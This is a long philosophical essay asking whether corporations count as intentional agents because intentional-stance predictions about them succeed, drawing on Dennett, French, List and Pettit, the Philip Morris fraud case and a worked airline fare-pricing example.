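# Are corporations intentional agents because we can predict them as if they were? The argument, its limits and its application to artificial agents

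## What it means to call a corporation an intentional agent

Corporate agency, in philosophy, is the idea that a company can have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own and act on them. Its defenders think "the firm wants to enter the Chinese market" can be literally true of the firm, in much the way that "Maria wants to move to Shanghai" can be true of Maria. Some philosophers conclude that companies' beliefs and desires are real because people who ascribe them to companies often predict correctly what the companies will do.

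People often attribute motives and intentions to corporations in ordinary speech. MacDonald (2019) observes that market analysts talk about how The Coca-Cola Company is expanding its market or what Apple has released, without mentioning the executives who made the decisions. Companies also try to present themselves as acting out of concern for customers or the environment. Yet people usually understand motives and intentions as states of a mind, or of something like a mind.

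Many people would readily accept the statement that Philip Morris knew that smoking causes disease and chose to hide it. Much of the evidence appears in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, largely upheld a finding that cigarette makers had run a joint scheme to deceive smokers. In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public worry about health. The following January the companies took out full-page newspaper advertisements calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven, and the industry maintained that position for more than forty years. But William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris as a scientist for eighteen years, testified that he never spoke with a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. In 1971 the company's president, Joseph Cullman, denied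 on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

The sentence about Philip Morris might be true because of Cullman's state of mind, the beliefs of the scientists and executives taken together, or some state of the company itself. The judges of the D.C. Circuit treated intention and knowledge differently. They reasoned that a corporation acts and wills only through its employees, so an intention to defraud had to belong to the particular officers who made, ordered or approved the false statements. They doubted the theory of "collective intent", on which a company could intend a fraud that no single employee intended, though they did not rule on it. But they cited an earlier decision under which a company's knowledge can accumulate from what various individuals know, and they allowed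 a court to infer fraud from internal research and memoranda even if the memoranda never reached the executive who spoke. On this approach, "knew" can be true of Philip Morris because of what many people knew between them, while "chose to hide" requires a particular person who meant to deceive. Philosophers who believe in corporate agency go further and hold that the company itself can be the real subject of both verbs.

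### What a corporation is

A corporation is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The legal scholars Macey and Strine (2020) criticise the US Supreme Court for treating corporations as associations of citizens in its 2010 ruling on political spending. They describe a corporation as a legally autonomous entity, conceptually distinct from its stockholders. This separation depends partly on what the philosopher Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, calls asset lock-in. Shareholders can sell their shares if they find buyers, but they cannot withdraw their capital from the firm, so the firm keeps its assets when its owners change. Directors and employees change too, so a claim about what Philip Morris has maintained since 1954 covers several generations of staff.

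A corporation's internal organisation matters more to the question of agency than its legal form. A corporation has offices, such as chief executive, head of research and general counsel, as well as the people who hold them. Its organisation chart and rules fix who may decide what, who reports to whom, and how individuals' reports, proposals and votes become a decision that counts as the company's. Suppose an engineer reports that a brake part is failing, the finance department estimates the cost of a recall, and the board votes to go ahead. The engineer has no authority to order a recall and the board members may know nothing about brakes, but together they produce a decision that binds the whole firm. Their successors would produce decisions through the same process.

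Pettit counts corporations, universities, political parties and states as agents because they have this kind of organisation. Informal groups, such as people sheltering together from the rain, lack it, so he does not count them as agents. In a later article, Pettit (2023) separates five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individual members, the authorising of a voice to speak for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The last three concern what the group can say and stand by, so they require more than goal-seeking.

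### Beliefs, desires and the rules that connect them with action

"Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose". A belief about the weather is an intentional state, even if someone picked it up by accident. On the standard analysis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), an intentional state has a subject, an attitude and a proposition. If Maria doubts that the last train has left, Maria is the subject, doubt is the attitude, and the proposition is that the last train has left. Someone else may have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as hope or fear. When the analysis is applied to the tobacco case, the subject is a company.

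An intentional agent is a system that acts on its own beliefs and desires. An intentional generalisation is a rule that connects these beliefs and desires with action, such as "an agent that wants X and believes that A brings X about tends to do A". The rule needs both a belief and a desire. Someone who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off the water and would rather not get wet, so we can't predict the action from the belief about rain alone. The rule describes only a tendency because a stronger desire can always lead the agent to do something else.

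People constantly apply such rules, even to other species. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can say which way the mouse will go without having read any maze experiments. The observer supposes that the mouse has noticed both, wants the cheese, wants to avoid the cat, and will act on those beliefs and desires. A business rival reasons the same way in predicting that a company will cut its prices because it wants market share and believes a price cut will win it.

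### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example in the same article is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent can use three methods, which Dennett calls stances.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the opponent could trace the electrical effects of a typed move through every circuit to the printed reply, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice. People mostly use this stance to explain breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

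Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and predicts from the program. An opponent who knows the program can work out its move by following the instructions by hand. They can do this at several levels of detail, treating the basic parts as transistors, as multipliers and dividers, or as components that generate strategies and test their consequences. At each level they assume that the parts do their jobs, so the prediction fails if one of them breaks.

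Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complicated for even their own designers to predict in this way. The opponent must instead take the intentional stance, assuming that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good, so that the computer will pick the most rational move. The opponent first ascribes goals to the computer, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and weighs them. The rules and the position on the board supply the constraints. Then the opponent ascribes information to the computer, which may include misinformation and information about the opponent's own failings, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Finally, the opponent works out the best move for a player with those goals and that information, and expects the computer to make it.

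Each change of stance saves labour but requires an extra assumption. Dennett called predictions from the intentional stance precarious. The program's goals and information may not single out one best move, the person predicting may not be good enough to find it, and a flaw in the program will upset a prediction that assumed there were none. Dennett saw it as a measure of the programmers' skill that such predictions came true often enough to be useful.

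The same three methods can be applied to a company, though not equally well. Nobody would try to predict a tobacco firm from the physics of its buildings and staff. From the design stance, one would look at its rules and routines, such as the legal department's review of every press release. From the intentional stance, one would reason that the firm wants to go on selling cigarettes, believes that admitting their harm would reduce sales and bring lawsuits, and will therefore keep denying it. The intentional stance was useful for the chess computer because the design stance had become unmanageable. It is less clear that the design stance is unmanageable for a corporation, since outsiders can sometimes read its procedures and can question its staff.

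In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition does not imply that the system really has them. Someone who prefers to speak of a computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" will make the same predictions as someone who speaks of its beliefs and desires, and Dennett was content with either wording. Anyone who wants to show that corporations *really* have beliefs therefore also needs an account of what it is to have a belief.

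### Two definitions of having an attitude

Two accounts dominate the debate about groups, and Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, states each as a definition.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if it has internal states with the right causal profile, whatever they are made of. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, whatever state arises from evidence of rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella. Because this definition mentions a desire, a full one has to define beliefs and desires together, replacing each name with a variable. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, has the form "there is some state *x* and some state *y* such that evidence of rain produces *x*, and *x* and *y* together lead to carrying an umbrella". If some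 state of a corporation arises from reports of strong demand and, combined with the firm's pursuit of profit, leads the firm to enter a market, that state is a candidate for the belief that the market will be profitable. Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein defend versions of this view for groups.

According to interpretivism, an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if an idealised interpreter, who knows all the facts about its behaviour and can process them, would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing them to it. Strohmaier illustrates this with the team that runs a department library. An observer sees the team sorting books and ascribes to it a desire for well-ordered shelves. The observer can then predict that if they leave a book on a table, the team will put it back. If every such prediction succeeds, the ascription is true, and no further fact about the team's inner workings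 could make it false. Strohmaier counts Deborah Tollefsen, Christian List and Philip Pettit as interpretivists. List and Pettit also describe their position as broadly functionalist.

The two definitions differ on whether an agent's internal workings matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. An interpretivist can attribute beliefs about tax deadlines to Rudolfo from behaviour alone, while a functionalist of the kind Strohmaier describes must also hold that something inside Rudolfo plays the right causal role.

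It is harder to say where the inside of a group begins, since a group has no skull to mark the boundary. Strohmaier proposes that a member's behaviour counts as the group's outward behaviour only when it engages with something outside the group. Librarians putting books on shelves would therefore count, but not their discussion of where the books should go. This is awkward for the tobacco case, because the internal memoranda that did so much to persuade the judges fall on the inside. An interpretivist can treat them as evidence of what the firm would do, but not as part of what constitutes its knowledge. The ascription of knowledge would have to rest on outward conduct, some of which supports it. For instance, the companies set up a separate centre to fund research on secondhand smoke so that the work would look independent, which they would have had less reason to do if they had expected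 reassuring results.

### Claims about the members

Many people who say that a company believes something may have its members in mind. Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that such sentences are only shorthand for saying that most members have the attitude. Philosophers call this a summative account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* collects the standard counterexamples, many of them from Margaret Gilbert. Every member of a philosophy department may privately think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet for fear of how the others would react, and it would be odd to ascribe that belief to the department. Conversely, politicians may vote for a ban under pressure from constituents although none of them personally favours it, and observers will still say that the group believes in the ban. Even if the politicians have only adopted a policy, the vote will guide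 what they do as a body, which is much of what people want to know when they ask what a group thinks.

Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention concerns individuals who act together. It holds that two people share an intention to wash the dishes when each intends that they wash the dishes, each intends to do it because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The theory does not add a third agent. Most employees of a large firm also could not meet its conditions, since a warehouse worker, for example, may neither know nor care that the firm intends to enter a new market. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) describes a bolder option, on which a single mental state has two or more subjects, as siblings share a parent. Even that differs from corporate agency in the literal sense, where the intention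 has only one subject, the company.

### Four questions about one company

People can easily confuse calling a corporation an intentional agent with calling it a legal person, a moral agent (something others can rightly hold responsible) or a conscious being.

Legal personality depends on what the law recognises, and an organisation can have either legal personality or agency without the other. Two trade bodies among the tobacco defendants, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, had shrunk to one adviser each by the end of the trial and existed only to wind up their affairs. They were still defendants in their own names, but they had hardly any behaviour left to predict. The trial court also found that the industry's joint enterprise had "knowingly and intentionally" defrauded smokers, though the enterprise was not a legal person. It was an informal association of companies,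 trade bodies and individuals, with a common purpose and a structure that survived changes of personnel.

Moral agency plausibly requires more than acting on beliefs and desires, since a mouse does that and nobody blames it for taking the cheese. Consciousness is a separate matter. Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires neither, and it sets no condition on what the system is made of. He counted this as an advantage because it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible. Similarly, a successful argument from prediction would show that Philip Morris had beliefs and aims, but would leave open whether it deserved blame for them or felt anything.

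## The argument from predictive success

The argument that corporations really have beliefs and desires has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intentional generalisations reliably predict how corporations behave.
2. Anything whose behaviour intentional generalisations reliably predict is an intentional agent.
3. Therefore, corporations are intentional agents.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is empirical, and researchers could test it by recording predictions about firms and counting how many come true. The second is philosophical, because no number of successful predictions could settle what it takes to be an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly dismiss group beliefs as fictions. Someone who does so can still find the fiction useful for prediction. On that view, companies have only as-if intentionality,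 meaning that they behave as if they had beliefs and desires but don't have any.

The word "reliably" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means only that the predictions sometimes come true, corporations qualify easily. But so does a thermostat, since anyone can predict it by supposing that it wants the room at 68 degrees, and few people would accept that this makes it an agent. A stricter meaning makes the philosophical premise more plausible but the empirical premise harder to establish. Defenders of the argument need a meaning that excludes thermostats and that corporations can still satisfy.

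Predictive success is evidence about particular firms, so it might support agency for a large airline and not for a shell company with no staff. Even if a company is an agent, it doesn't follow that its beliefs are anything over and above the attitudes of its members. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen describes group-agent realism as including the further claim that a group's intentional states are irreducible to those of its members.

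### Predicting the response to a price cut

An observer can predict a firm's prices the way the opponent in Dennett's example predicts the chess computer's moves. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) writes that an explanation of this kind assumes that the system has several options, evaluates them in some way from the point of view of its goals, and chooses one on that basis.

An imaginary airline carries 1,000 passengers a day between two cities. It charges each passenger £100 and spends £50 on carrying them. A rival cuts its fare from £100 to £80, and an analyst wants to predict what the airline will do.

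The analyst first ascribes to the airline the goal of making as much profit on this route as it can, because its annual reports set a profit target for every route and it has closed two routes that missed their targets. The airline told its investors last year that it had lost half its passengers on a similar route when a competitor undercut it by £20. The analyst then infers that it expects to lose half of them here too if it doesn't change its fare. The trade press also widely reported that the rival has just leased cheaper aircraft, so the airline probably believes that the lower fare will last. The analyst can now compare the options as the airline would see them.

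| Option | Passengers the airline expects each day | Profit on each | Expected daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fare at £100 | 500 | £50 | £25,000 |
| Match the rival at £80 | 1,000 | £30 | £30,000 |
| Undercut the rival at £70 | 1,200 | £20 | £24,000 |
| Leave the route | 0 | none | £0 |

The analyst predicts that the airline will match the rival's fare. This prediction depends heavily on how many passengers the airline believes it would lose by keeping its old fare. Matching would earn £30,000 a day, and keeping the old fare would earn the same if 400 passengers left, so the airline should match only if it expects to lose more than 400.

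Suppose that the airline is wrong and only 200 passengers would leave. Keeping the fare at £100 would then earn £40,000 a day. An analyst who knew this should still predict that the airline will match, because it will act on its own forecast. Someone who predicted from the true state of the market and the profit motive alone would expect it to keep its fare. Cases in which a firm is mistaken are therefore especially good tests of whether ascribing beliefs to it helps us predict what it will do.

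The analyst also has to say beforehand what would count as failure. The prediction might be that the fare will be between £75 and £85 within two weeks. It fails if the airline stays at £100, drops to £60 or abandons the route. The analyst cannot save the prediction by deciding afterwards that the airline must have cared about its prestige. They could reasonably revise the goal if they found a strategy paper, written before the price cut, in which the board put prestige above profit, but they should then use the revised goal to predict something else. A single miss would not refute the ascriptions, since intentional generalisations describe tendencies and a pilots' strike might intervene. Either frequent misses or the discovery that people predict just as well by assuming that airlines always match their rivals' fares would refute them.

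### How philosophers have developed the argument

Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) begins with how a company is organised. French held that every corporation has a corporate internal decision (CID) structure, which consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural and others are contained in company policy. French's example is Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. Executives read reports from their staff and vote, and each may have private motives. French thought that if they follow the company's procedures and their decision carries out its established policy, people can correctly redescribe their actions as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for its own reasons.

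French took the idea of redescription from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an event is a person's action if they intended it under at least one description. The same event can be described as an executive raising a hand and as a corporation joining a cartel. An observer can identify the corporate intention years later by checking the vote against the company's procedures and policy, even if nobody predicted the vote. French's account could therefore count a decision as the company's own even if its policies were so numerous and loosely worded that no outsider could have guessed which one it would follow.

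Weaver thought that French relied on the idea that corporations are intentional systems but had hardly developed it. *Corporations as Intentional Systems* (1998) uses Dennett's work to develop it further. On Dennett's definition, a company is an intentional system because people can predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. Its decision structure only helps to explain why they can. A firm with no organisation chart would qualify if its behaviour were predictable enough in this way. Weaver also concluded that corporations are, in many important ways, indistinguishable from humans. The mouse and the chess computer satisfy Dennett's definition too, so the definition alone cannot support that conclusion.

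Deborah Tollefsen's dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), defends interpretivism but requires more than predictability. It argues that an interpretable agent must have a rational point of view, a standpoint from which the agent deliberates and its actions make sense, and to which others can assign authority and responsibility. Tollefsen argues that organisations have such a standpoint. For example, a pricing manager at the airline can ask "what should we do, given our targets?" and answer for the airline, while privately hoping to move to a competitor.

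Tollefsen illustrates the idea with a naval blockade in an article of the same year, *Organizations as true believers*. Wang, Graf and Werner retell the example in *An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*. Someone who wants to know why ships in the blockade have opened fire reads the Navy's published rules of engagement, which express the Navy's rational point of view. Under conditions specified in the rules, the Navy will fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent, so the reader can explain past gunfire and predict more of it. Wang and colleagues add that someone who considered only individual commanders' beliefs and desires would miss the procedures that limit what commanders may decide and the larger strategies that those procedures come from.

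The example is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. Someone who reads a rulebook and predicts that sailors will follow it is close to taking the design stance, because they are predicting the Navy's behaviour from what it is set up to do. The intentional stance is still of some use, since somebody has to judge whether an approaching ship is hostile, and predicting that judgement requires considering what the Navy has learned about the ship. But the example would be more convincing if people could use the Navy's aims and information to predict its response to a situation that its rules did not cover.

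In *Groups as Agents* (2015), Tollefsen maintains that groups really have attitudes and that people who ascribe attitudes to them are picking out real patterns. But in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025), Tollefsen adds that ascribing attitudes to institutions also makes the institutions more predictable.

Christian List and Philip Pettit begin *Group Agency* (2011) by describing an agent as something that has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things are to be, and a capacity to act on both to bring the world into line with its motivations. Pettit illustrates this in a later paper with a small robot that moves among bottles. When the lights are on, it goes over to any bottle that appears to be lying on its side and stands it up. A photograph of a fallen bottle can fool it, and it may knock a bottle off the table if the bottle is too near the edge. Pettit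 still thinks people can reasonably ascribe representations to the robot, because it reacts so reliably to fallen bottles across so many different stimuli.

The robot's lapses are departures from standards of rationality, of which List and Pettit distinguish three types:

- Attitude-to-fact standards concern the fit between an agent's attitudes and the world. The robot breaches one when it takes a photograph for a bottle, and an airline would breach one if it went on believing that a route was full after months of falling ticket sales.
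- Attitude-to-attitude standards concern the fit between attitudes. An airline would breach one if it planned its fleet on the assumption that a rival was about to collapse and its fares on the assumption that the same rival would be competing for years.
- Attitude-to-action standards require an agent to act as its attitudes say it should. The robot that knocks a bottle off the table falls short here, as would an airline that resolved to match a fare and never changed the price on its website.

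No real agent always meets these standards, and List and Pettit require only that an agent meet them well enough under favourable conditions. The standards matter for prediction because someone using the intentional stance works out what a system *ought* to believe and do. If an airline ignored its sales figures, an analyst who inferred its beliefs from those figures would get them wrong. If it held contradictory beliefs, the analyst could derive opposite predictions from them. If it did not act on its decisions, even perfect knowledge of its beliefs and goals would be little help in predicting its actions.

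Groups have particular difficulty keeping their attitudes consistent. When a group takes a majority vote on each of several connected questions, its answers can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma, and because of it List and Pettit give much attention to how a group forms its attitudes. French was interested in decision procedures because they show whose decision something is. For List and Pettit, a procedure also has to produce attitudes coherent enough to guide action.

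### Whether beliefs and desires have to be causes

Austen Clark's *Beliefs and Desires Incorporated* (1994) notes that intentional generalisations apply to corporate behaviour as well as to human behaviour, and concludes that explanations in terms of belief and desire may not be causal, even for people.

Somebody might arrive at this conclusion by considering the airline. Suppose it matches the rival's fare because it believes its passengers will leave if it doesn't. Someone who searched its offices would find a forecast in a spreadsheet, meeting minutes, an email from the head of pricing and a change to the booking system. All of these have causes and effects, but none is obviously the belief. If people can still predict what the airline will do by ascribing the belief to it, then such predictions can succeed without identifying an inner cause. Their success with human beings therefore does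 not prove that they identify inner causes in human beings.

*An argument against the causal theory of action explanation* (2000) reaches a similar result without mentioning firms. It argues that beliefs do not causally explain behaviour, because they could do so only if they were brain states, and they are not. It proposes instead that we explain an action teleologically, by identifying the goal towards which someone directed it, as in "Maria went to the kitchen in order to get a drink".

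These arguments assume that a cause must be some identifiable item inside the system. On List's less demanding account, a mental state causes an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens. This means that the agent would not have acted without the state, and with it would still have acted in similar circumstances. List's example is a committee member who raises an arm because they intend to vote yes. The exact pattern of activity in their brain is too specific to be the relevant cause, since they would still have raised the arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

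The airline's belief could pass the same test. If the airline had expected to lose only 200 passengers, it would have kept its fare at £100. If it had expected to lose 500 but a different manager had written the forecast, or the board had met on another day, it would still have cut the fare. On List's account, this makes the belief a cause of the fare cut, even though nobody could locate the belief physically within the airline.

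Whether belief-desire explanation must be causal affects what the argument from prediction can establish. Functionalists define a belief partly by what it causes, so they need something in the company that has the right effects. If Clark is right that such explanation need not be causal, a functionalist could grant that the airline is highly predictable and still doubt that it has beliefs. An interpretivist would not have this doubt, because interpretivism holds that successfully interpreting the airline as having beliefs is enough for it to have them.

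### Prediction as a definition and as evidence

The philosophical premise has two readings. On the constitutive reading, being an intentional agent consists in being predictable in this way. On the evidential reading, such predictability is a sign of agency, but agency itself consists in something else.

Dennett gives the best-known statement of the constitutive reading in his later work. List quotes his 2009 definition, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Dennett's 1971 definition was less demanding, since occasional predictive success could satisfy it. It also left open whether an intentional system really has beliefs, so the argument about corporations cannot rest on that definition alone.

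List finds the constitutive reading too interpretivist, because it makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He proposes instead that if people can explain a system well from the intentional stance, they have evidence that it really is an agent, especially if they cannot explain it adequately without that stance. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive. Being able to drive does not consist in having a licence, since some licence holders have forgotten how to drive and some people drive well without one.

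List also compares agency with gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how bodies move, but they do not think gravity is merely the success of their explanations. A passage in *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) similarly holds that beliefs and desires are as secure as electrons because predictive success is all that supports belief in either. The comparison shows at most that predictive success can justify belief in things nobody observes directly. It does not favour the constitutive reading, since electrons presumably existed before anyone had a theory to predict their behaviour.

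Dennett has a reply to the complaint that he makes agency depend on the observer. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index days ahead by tracking subatomic particles, without needing the intentional stance. Dennett argues that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from that stance. For example, a broker could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, or a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. To the Martians these would be entirely different movements of particles. On this version of the constitutive reading, observers discover the patterns rather than invent them. This version suits companies well because one employee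 can often stand in for another.

On the constitutive reading, the philosophical premise is a definition, and the argument is deductive. If an airline is predictable enough, no discovery about its workings could show that it lacks beliefs. Critics who accept the predictions have to attack the definition, for instance by describing something that is just as predictable but plainly has no beliefs.

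On the evidential reading, the premise is a claim about what best explains the predictive success, and the conclusion is only probable. Other evidence can outweigh it. The strength of the inference also depends on how likely the success would have been if the company were *not* an agent. Bayes' theorem makes this precise: the odds that the company is an agent, after someone has seen the predictions succeed, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio

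P(success | agent) / P(success | not an agent).

Suppose an analyst would expect this much predictive success with a probability of 0.9 if the airline were an agent and 0.3 if it were not. The success should then triple the analyst's odds that the airline is an agent. But a company that was not an agent, only many sensible people following procedures, might be just as predictable. Both probabilities would then be 0.9, their ratio would be 1, and the analyst would have learned nothing about whether the airline is an agent.

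The evidential reading also allows for agents that nobody can predict. Every analyst might fail to predict a secretive firm that deliberately varied its tactics, but its board papers might still show that it formed plans and carried them out. A defender of the constitutive reading would have to answer that an ideal interpreter, who knew all the facts, could have predicted what the firm did.

### What a predictive standard has to specify

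Both readings need an account of how much predictive success is enough. Dennett's phrase "usefully and voluminously" gives a rough idea of what he had in mind but no threshold. A usable standard has to specify how accurate the predictions must be, what range of situations they must cover, how much effort they may take, and which rival method the intentional stance must beat.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of accuracy. If an airline matches seven of its rivals' ten price cuts, someone who always predicts a match will be right 70 per cent of the time without ascribing any beliefs to the airline. Vague predictions are also a problem, because "the airline will respond to competition" can hardly fail. One remedy is to ask for probabilities and score them. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster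 gave an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the airline example, a forecaster who always gives a match a probability of 0.7 scores 0.21. An analyst who used the airline's beliefs to distinguish the cases, and gave a match a probability of 0.9 in the seven cases where it happened and 0.2 in the other three, would score 0.019. The difference measures how much the ascriptions improved the predictions.

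The range of situations matters because a system may be predictable in only one respect. The thermostat's "desire" for a warm room predicts only when its switch will close. If the airline really wants to make money from its route and believes that passengers there choose mainly on price, the analyst should be able to predict from the same desire and belief that it will oppose a new airport charge, feature fares more than meals in its advertisements, and refuse to sell its landing slots to the rival. Predictions about situations the airline has not met before are the most telling, because in familiar ones it may only be repeating what it did last time.

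Intentional prediction can be economical in two ways, by saving the predictor work and by ascribing few beliefs and desires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes the intentional systems of Dennett's early theory as those that people can predict *most efficiently* by using the intentional stance. An analyst who relies on a few public documents does much less work than one who interviews the whole pricing department. The number of ascriptions matters because an analyst who invents a new desire for every surprising action can make any record look rational, even a random one. Ascriptions deserve credit when a small, stable set of them accounts for many different actions.

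The hardest choice to settle is which rival method to compare with the intentional stance. Wang and colleagues adopt a criterion on which a system is a genuine believer if people can reliably interpret or predict it from the intentional stance, and if doing so gives them predictive power they did not have before. The second condition excludes systems that people already predict well by other means, but it also makes the result depend on what those people know. If a former employee published the airline's pricing manual, and analysts could then predict every fare by following it, the intentional stance would no longer give them any new predictive power. On a constitutive reading of the criterion, the airline would stop having beliefs because the manual had been published.

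The evidential reading avoids this result because the leak changes only what people have reason to think about the airline. Defenders of the constitutive reading can avoid it too, but they need a comparison that does not depend on which methods are available. They cannot require the intentional stance to be more accurate than every possible rival, because Dennett's Martians could predict human beings from physics alone, and nobody would then count as a believer.

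Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, offers a more promising comparison. We can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, which a single type of mechanism explains without mentioning a goal. Since one mechanical account covers the same behaviour, the intentional account adds nothing. Bennett thinks that intentional explanation is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains.

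This test gives different results for different firms. If the airline's software automatically copied the rival's fare every night, its pricing would be like the thermostat, and it would be pointless to say that the airline wanted to keep its passengers. But the airline might match one price cut through its software, answer another by negotiating cheaper fuel, and meet a third by asking a regulator to investigate the rival, with a different department responsible each time. An analyst who knew only the separate mechanisms behind these responses would have no reason to group them together. An analyst who ascribed to the airline a desire to protect its profit on the route, and suitable beliefs about what would work in each case, could predict all three, whether or not the airline published its pricing manual.

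## Objections to prediction as a test of agency

Someone could accept that an analyst can predict the airline's fares, advertising and lobbying by ascribing to it a desire for profit, and still deny that the airline wants anything. That person rejects the argument's philosophical premise, that anything we can reliably predict using intentional generalisations is an intentional agent. Some critics of the premise point to predictable things that seem plainly not to be agents. Others think the predictions succeed only because the people in companies have beliefs and desires.

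### Thermostats, plants and chess machines

In *Corporate Moral Agency*, Danley (1980) argued that French had changed the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use it in the ordinary way. Danley thought that corporations intend things in a very different sense from people, and that a sense loose enough to cover corporations would also cover plants, animals and machines, including a chess computer. Danley suggested thinking of the corporation as a kind of machine that people design, modify and operate, and that a few of them control for their own benefit. On this view, anyone worried about what the machine does should look to its designers and operators.

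Dennett used the chess computer as his main example of an intentional system, so it would not have troubled him. Thermostats and plants are more awkward for him. His fullest answer is in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he asks what it takes for a pattern to be really present in data.

Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description. A pattern can therefore be real even if it has exceptions. He considers pictures made of 900 dots, in which a program prints black and white stripes and then flips some of the dots at random. A complete list of the dots takes 900 binary digits, one for each. If only nine dots are wrong, someone can instead describe the picture by giving the rule for the stripes and the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes ten binary digits, so the exceptions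 take 90, and the whole description is much shorter than the list. But if the program flips each dot with a probability of one half, no rule for stripes will shorten the description.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone can work out the grid's next state exactly by applying the rule to every cell. But some groups of five live cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move diagonally across the grid, and an observer who tracks them can predict most of what will happen with far less work. A large enough arrangement of cells can function as a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised this could predict what the cells would do by working out good chess moves. Someone who only applied the rule to each cell would predict every state correctly without noticing the chess game.

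For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. They are worth ascribing only if a simpler method would miss something. This excludes the thermostat, since the single mechanism that Bennett described already accounts for everything it does.

Plants are harder to exclude. A single mechanism explains why a seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light: a growth hormone collects on its shaded side. But a plant short of water may close the pores in its leaves, shed some of the leaves and grow its roots towards damp soil. These responses involve different mechanisms, and we can group them by saying that the plant is trying to save water, much as we grouped the airline's responses to its rival by its desire to protect a route. A defender of the predictive standard can answer that the plant has only a few responses and a botanist can list what triggers each of them, whereas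 an airline can meet a threat by doing something it has never done before. That is a good reason to rank the airline far above the plant, but it doesn't establish a sharp boundary between them, and Dennett did not think there was one.

"Real Patterns" also conflates short descriptions with ones that are easy to use. Dennett defines a pattern by the length of a description, but he rests his case for the intentional stance largely on the labour it saves. A chess program may be only a few thousand lines long, and those lines fix every move in every game the computer could play. Judged by length, the program is an excellent description of the computer's behaviour, and the intentional stance is better only because following the program by hand takes so long. The length test favours the intentional stance more for companies than for chess computers. Nobody has a short program that generates an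 airline's decisions, since its written rules are loosely worded and leave much to the judgement of the staff. If the chess computer counts as an intentional system, then a large company has at least as good a claim.

Danley would reply that this only confirms the charge of changing the subject. According to Stich, Dennett compared his project with Church's thesis, which identifies the informal idea of a mechanical procedure in mathematics with the precise notion of computability by a Turing machine. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the informal idea has no exact definition, but mathematicians generally accept it because the precise notion is so useful. Dennett similarly offered "intentional system" as an improved replacement for parts of our everyday talk about minds, so he changes the meaning openly. But somebody who asks whether the airline *really* believes that its passengers will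 leave may be asking in the old sense, and saying that it does in the new sense doesn't answer the question.

The reply to Danley therefore succeeds against the thermostat example and partly succeeds against the plant example. Defenders of the predictive standard still have to accept that the chess computer is an agent. That would be a serious problem if being an intentional agent were enough to make something a moral person, as French thought it was for corporations. It is a much smaller problem if being an agent does not settle whether we can blame something or owe it anything.

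### Real and as-if intentionality

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that individual members of an organisation are always causally responsible for anything it does, and that people who attribute intentions to a corporation are only ever attributing as-if intentionality to it. They may do so to describe how the company is behaving or to tell its employees what to work towards, and "The company intends to double its exports" can be used for either purpose.

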